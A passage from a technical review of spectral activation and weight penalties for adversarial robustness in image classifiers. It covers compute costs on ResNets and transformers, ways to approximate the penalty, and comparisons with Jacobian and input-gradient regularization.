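For such small networks, one can also compute a lower bound on the true robustness. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the input to a hidden unit changes by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. These ranges give a lower limit on the correct class's lead over the other classes. If that limit is positive, no attack within ε can change the classification. The accuracy guaranteed this way will probably be far below the accuracy under attack, because the units can't all reach their worst values at once. But if the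 penalized network's guaranteed accuracy were higher than the unregularized network's accuracy under attack, the penalized network would certainly be more robust.

### The level that current defences reach

On CIFAR-10, the standard test is AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. RobustBench, a standardized benchmark with a collection of trained models (Ecosyste.ms, *RobustBench*), ranks defences by this measure. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported 74% accuracy in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. That result is two years old, so a new comparison should use the leaderboard's latest entry.

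The 2022 sweep used a smaller ε on this dataset and weaker attacks, so its accuracies aren't comparable with this figure. Even under the same attack, a comparison with the leading models would reveal little about the spectrum's effect, because those models are far larger and train on attacked images. A more informative test would adversarially train a small network with and without the spectral penalty and compare the AutoAttack accuracies.

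## Applying the penalty to larger networks

The spectral penalty is hard to apply to large networks because it needs the covariance matrix of a whole layer, and flattening all of a convolutional layer's channels into one vector makes the layer very wide.

### The cost of one wide layer

An early layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 typically has 64 channels at 32 × 32 positions, which makes 65,536 activations per image. The table compares it with other layers, at four bytes per number and with the rule of 1.5 images per activation:

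| Layer | Activations | Covariance matrix | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of the 2020 one-layer network | 2,000 | 16 MB | 3,000 |
| 64 channels at 32 × 32 | 65,536 | 17 GB | 98,304 |
| First layer of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 64 channels at 112 × 112 | 802,816 | 2.6 TB | 1.2 million |

The stored eigenvectors of the 65,536-unit layer take up another 17 GB. One of the graphics cards used in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, an RTX 3080, has 10 or 12 GB of memory.

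The time for an eigendecomposition grows with the cube of the width N, so this layer takes about 35,000 times as long as the 2,000-unit layer. A full decomposition needs roughly 10N³ operations, which at ten trillion operations per second takes about five minutes per epoch for each such layer. This is slow but possible.

The number of images is a harder limit, because the rule requires batches of about 98,000 and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Even the full training set yields at most 49,999 non-zero eigenvalues out of 65,536, so at least 15,537 are exactly zero whatever the network learns. Adding mirrored copies would double the set to 100,000 images, but the copies would not be independent samples.

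An implementation can avoid the 17 GB covariance matrix by computing the B × B matrix of inner products between the centred activations of B images. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor. With 6,000 images, the smaller matrix takes up 144 MB, but it provides no additional information about the tail.

The 2020 code used unusually large batches, from 1,500 images up to 6,000 for the convolutional networks. A batch of 6,000 satisfies the rule for up to 4,000 activations. The first convolutional layer had 16 channels on 28 × 28 images, which gives at least 10,816 activations before pooling. The code could therefore have followed the rule only by penalizing that layer after pooling, when it has about a quarter as many activations.

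Large networks are usually trained with much smaller batches. Kong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches of 128, or about 10,000 weight updates per epoch, compared with 20 in the 2020 one-layer experiment. With that many updates, eigenvectors stored once per epoch would be badly out of date.

### The dispute over natural images

Peer reviewers of the paper by Nassar and colleagues raised the question of scale in 2020. One warned that datasets like CIFAR generally need a high initial learning rate, which makes the stored eigenvectors inaccurate. Nassar and colleagues replied that MNIST's simplicity let them isolate the effect of the spectrum, which might not have been possible on CIFAR-10. They also argued that digits and photographs both have many intrinsic dimensions, so the theory gives a target close to 1/n for both.

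After this reply, the same reviewer pointed out that a batch as large as the widest layer might not fit in a graphics card's memory. The reviewer did not want to dismiss the method for this, but asked for a discussion of its limits. The area chair for the paper by Nassar and colleagues was not convinced that testing on natural images would require too much computation, and thought it inappropriate to leave those tests to future work.

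The area chair was right about the networks in the paper. A hidden layer of 2,000 units has a 16 MB covariance matrix whether the input is a digit or a photograph. Holzhausen and colleagues later ran a one-layer experiment on CIFAR-10. In the small convolutional network, moving from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 images increases the number of activations in the early layers by only about 30%. The reviewer's point does hold for the residual networks that people usually train on CIFAR-10.

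The area chair suggested saving computation by shrinking the images and using fewer of them. Shrinking the images to 16 × 16 would ease the batch problem, because a layer of 64 channels would then have only 16,384 activations and need a batch of about 25,000. Using fewer images would make the shortage worse.

The area chair wanted the test mainly because photographs have a different spectrum from digits, and the argument from intrinsic dimension also did not address this difference. A 1/n target later brought no gain on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the difference matters.

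### Ways to shrink the problem

Several changes would make the penalty practical to compute for the layer of 65,536 activations, but most also change what the penalty controls. In the table, "proposal" means that none of the three studies describes the method, though other groups may have tried it.

| Method | Matrix to decompose | What the penalty controls | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance over channels only | 64 × 64 | How channels vary together at one position | Proposal |
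| Averaging over blocks of 8 × 8 positions | 1,024 × 1,024 | Coarse spatial patterns | Proposal |
| Random projection to 1,000 dimensions | 1,000 × 1,000 | The leading eigenvalues, with a distorted tail | Proposal |
| Running average over batches | 65,536 × 65,536 | The whole spectrum, averaged over recent weights | Proposal |
| One covariance matrix per spatial frequency | 1,024 matrices of 64 × 64 | The whole spectrum, if image statistics are the same everywhere | Proposal |
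| Late layers only | 512 × 512 in ResNet-18 | The features that the readout uses | Tried in 2020 |

**Channels only.** This method treats every position in every image as a separate sample of 64 channel activations. A batch of 128 images then supplies 131,072 samples, although neighbouring ones are similar. The penalty no longer depends on how different positions vary together, so layers with very different full spectra can have the same channel covariance. For example, the full layer has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues if all positions in an image always have the same activations, but it can have 65,536 if the positions vary independently.

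Averaging over 8 × 8 blocks leaves 16 positions and reduces the batch to 1,536 images. A pattern that alternates between neighbouring positions averages to zero, so even a strong one has no effect on the penalty. This could be a serious loss, because Kong and colleagues found that robust networks had fewer units tuned to fine detail than ordinary ones. At the end of a residual network, averaging loses nothing that the readout uses, because the network averages each channel over all positions before classifying.

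**Random projection** replaces the 65,536 activations with 1,000 random weighted sums of them. If the weights are normally distributed, this affects the eigenvalues in the same way as estimating them from only 1,000 normally distributed samples. The components beyond rank 1,000 add a roughly constant amount to every eigenvalue. For an exact 1/n spectrum with λ₁ = 1, this amount is about 0.004, which is 40% of the 100th eigenvalue and four times the 1,000th. This makes the tail look too flat, so the penalty makes the true spectrum steeper than intended. The theorem by Paquette and colleagues on random layers does not cover this case, because it requires α above 1.

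**Running averages.** An implementation can blend each batch's covariance into a stored average. If each new batch of 128 images contributes 1%, the average is about as precise as one over 25,000 images, enough for a layer of 17,000 activations under the 1.5-times rule. A longer average covers more images but includes activations computed with older network weights. Because the current batch supplies only 1% of the matrix, the penalty's gradient is 100 times smaller unless the implementation scales it up. Running averages don't shrink the matrix, so they work best alongside a method that does.

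**Spatial frequencies.** If the statistics of the activations are the same everywhere in the image, the covariance between two positions depends only on the displacement between them. A Fourier transform over positions then splits the large matrix into 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, one for each spatial frequency. They occupy about 34 MB, and the 1.5-times rule requires only 96 images. Photographs only roughly meet this condition because objects tend to be near the centre, and ignoring the remaining correlations between frequencies makes the spectrum look flatter than it is. This still seems the most promising proposal because it keeps both fine detail and the relations between positions.

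The penalty could be applied only to late layers. ResNet-18 passes 512 averaged features to its readout, so a batch of 768 is enough to estimate their spectrum. In the 2020 experiments, penalizing only the last hidden layer helped the convolutional network but not the dense one. On ImageNet, the penalty would also interfere with class separation, since the means of 1,000 classes can span all 512 dimensions. Kong and colleagues suggest shaping the spectra of shallow and middle layers, where the penalty takes the most computing resources.

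### No known test on a large network

No one appears to have published a test of a 1/n activation penalty on a residual network, a transformer or ImageNet, although a small study could easily have gone unnoticed. In 2022, Kong and colleagues described a computationally tractable version for large-scale image classification as important future work.

Gerum and colleagues list the small size of their networks as a limitation. They speculate that transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each, might do best with α far below 1. They base this on exponents that Ghosh and colleagues measured in networks trained without a penalty, so their speculation is only weak guidance for choosing a target α.

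Applying the penalty to a transformer also requires choosing which activations to include. A standard base-size vision transformer has 197 vectors of 768 numbers in each layer, or 151,296 activations. Penalizing only the vector that the readout uses would reduce this to 768, but would leave the spectrum across patches unconstrained.

### Correlations in large networks

The adversarially trained ResNets that Kong and colleagues examined had spectra slightly closer to those of visual cortex than ordinary ResNets did. To test this more widely, they compared 40 ImageNet models, 14 of which had some form of robust training. For each model, they used the exponent from the layer that best predicted neural responses in macaque V1.

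Across all 40 models, the correlation between the exponent and accuracy under attack was 0.362, so the exponent accounted for about 13% of the variation in robustness. This weak relationship did not hold when the layer was chosen with a different regression method. Results were more consistent within an architecture, where the robust version generally had the higher exponent.

A model's ability to predict V1 responses correlated much more strongly with its robustness (0.772) than the exponent did. Similarity to cortex may therefore matter in ways that the exponent does not capture. Robust training may also teach a network to ignore fine detail, which would both make it harder to attack and steepen its spectrum. In that case, steepening the spectrum directly would not necessarily make the network ignore the details that attacks exploit.

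Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that one exponent suits every architecture in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*. They compared spectral statistics of the weights of 116 pretrained models with how much accuracy the models lost on data unlike their training data. The average strength of the correlation was 0.245 when they pooled all models, but 0.824 when they grouped them by architecture and training method and chose a statistic for each group. The direction of the correlation also differed between groups.

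These group results are tentative because each group has only 5 to 16 models and the best statistic differs between groups. In six of the fifteen groups, the number of parameters predicted the loss of accuracy at least as well as the best statistic did. The study also did not measure resistance to adversarial attacks, and it did not measure activation spectra in this comparison.

### Penalizing the weights instead

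Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, trained larger networks with a penalty that is also called spectral but acts on weight matrices. They start from a lower limit on the size of a successful attack. If g(s) is the lead of the correct class a over a rival b, and w_a and w_b are their readout weights, a change to image s that makes b win must have a Euclidean length of at least

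g(s) / (‖w_a − w_b‖ · max ‖J‖)

Here ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the features can amplify a small change, and the maximum is over all images within a chosen distance of s. Finding this maximum during training would be too expensive, so they simplify it:

1. They consider the Jacobian only at s itself.
2. They replace its size with an upper limit. If no activation function has a slope above 1, ‖J‖ is at most the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices. The largest singular value, σ(W), is the most by which W can lengthen a vector.
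3. They replace the product of the squared values with a sum, which is easier to differentiate.

For a network with L layers of weights, the penalty is

(γ/2) · Σ σ(W_l)², with l running from 1 to L − 1

where γ sets its strength. The sum leaves out the readout, because people often replace that layer when they reuse a network's features for a new task.

This penalty scales well because it needs neither a covariance matrix nor a minimum batch size. A convolution between two layers of 64 channels at 32 × 32 positions corresponds to a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix, but the convolution applies the same filters at every position, so a Fourier transform splits the matrix into 1,024 small ones. Yang and colleagues estimate the largest singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. For ResNet-18, they ran one iteration every 24 weight updates.

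They measured robustness as the average distance from a correctly classified image to the nearest misclassified one that an attack could find. Compared with training without the penalty, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer on MNIST | Slightly lower | Larger |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Higher | Larger |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels, then a new readout | Slightly higher | Slightly larger |
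| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | About the same, 96% | Substantially larger |

In the supervised ResNet-18, most of the gain came from images that had been close to a decision boundary. For the ResNet-50, the best approach was to use the penalty during ImageNet training and then fine-tune without it. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced robustness.

The training method, Barlow Twins, may help explain why the gain without labels is small. It pushes the correlation matrix between features of two altered copies of each image toward the identity, which favours a flat spectrum. Nobody seems to have tested whether this counteracts the penalty. Barlow Twins also shows that a loss based on correlations between features is computationally practical for residual networks.

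The attack, called Tangent Attack, uses only the network's predicted label, so uninformative gradients can't affect it. It starts from a misclassified noisy copy of the image and moves closer to the original while staying at the decision boundary. It may miss the closest misclassified image, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the smallest change that causes an error. Yang and colleagues did not test their networks with PGD or AutoAttack, and they measured the total length of a change rather than the largest change to any pixel.

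These results are not evidence for a 1/n activation spectrum, because the weight penalty depends on the scale of the weights, which need not affect α, and does not depend on the smaller singular values, which can affect it. The two penalties could be complementary, since the weight penalty limits the scale, which the activation penalty does not constrain.

### What is usable at scale now

Adversarial training works on large image classifiers but can be many times slower than ordinary training, because it constructs attacks at every step. Kong and colleagues used adversarially trained ImageNet models that another group had released. For someone who needs a robust classifier, starting from such a model takes the least computation.

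Training a new model takes less compute with penalties on derivatives. Computing the full Jacobian J takes a lot of compute when there are many classes, but a random estimate is enough. If v is a random unit vector with one entry for each of C classes, the squared length of Jᵀv is on average 1/C of the sum of squared entries of J. Each estimate needs one extra backward pass through the network, however wide its layers are.

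*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) tested a Jacobian penalty on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The penalty improved robustness to white noise and to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results under strong PGD attacks.

Input-gradient regularization penalizes only the gradient of the loss and can avoid second derivatives. Kong and colleagues describe a version that moves the image a small distance h along the gradient, to a point z, and adds

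(λ/h²) · (L(z) − L(s))²

to the loss, where λ is the strength of the penalty. For small h, the loss rises by about h times the length of the gradient, so the term is close to λ‖∇L(s)‖². Their 14 robust ImageNet models included some trained by this method.

Adrián Rodríguez-Muñoz, Tongzhou Wang and Antonio Torralba (2024) report a stronger result for gradient penalties at this scale in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. On ImageNet, penalizing the input gradient of clean images gave 52% accuracy under attack, compared with 56% for adversarial training with three-step PGD, and used about 60% as much compute. The method worked well in vision transformers with smooth activation functions and much less well with rectified linear units. Anyone using such a penalty should test the model with the full AutoAttack suite.
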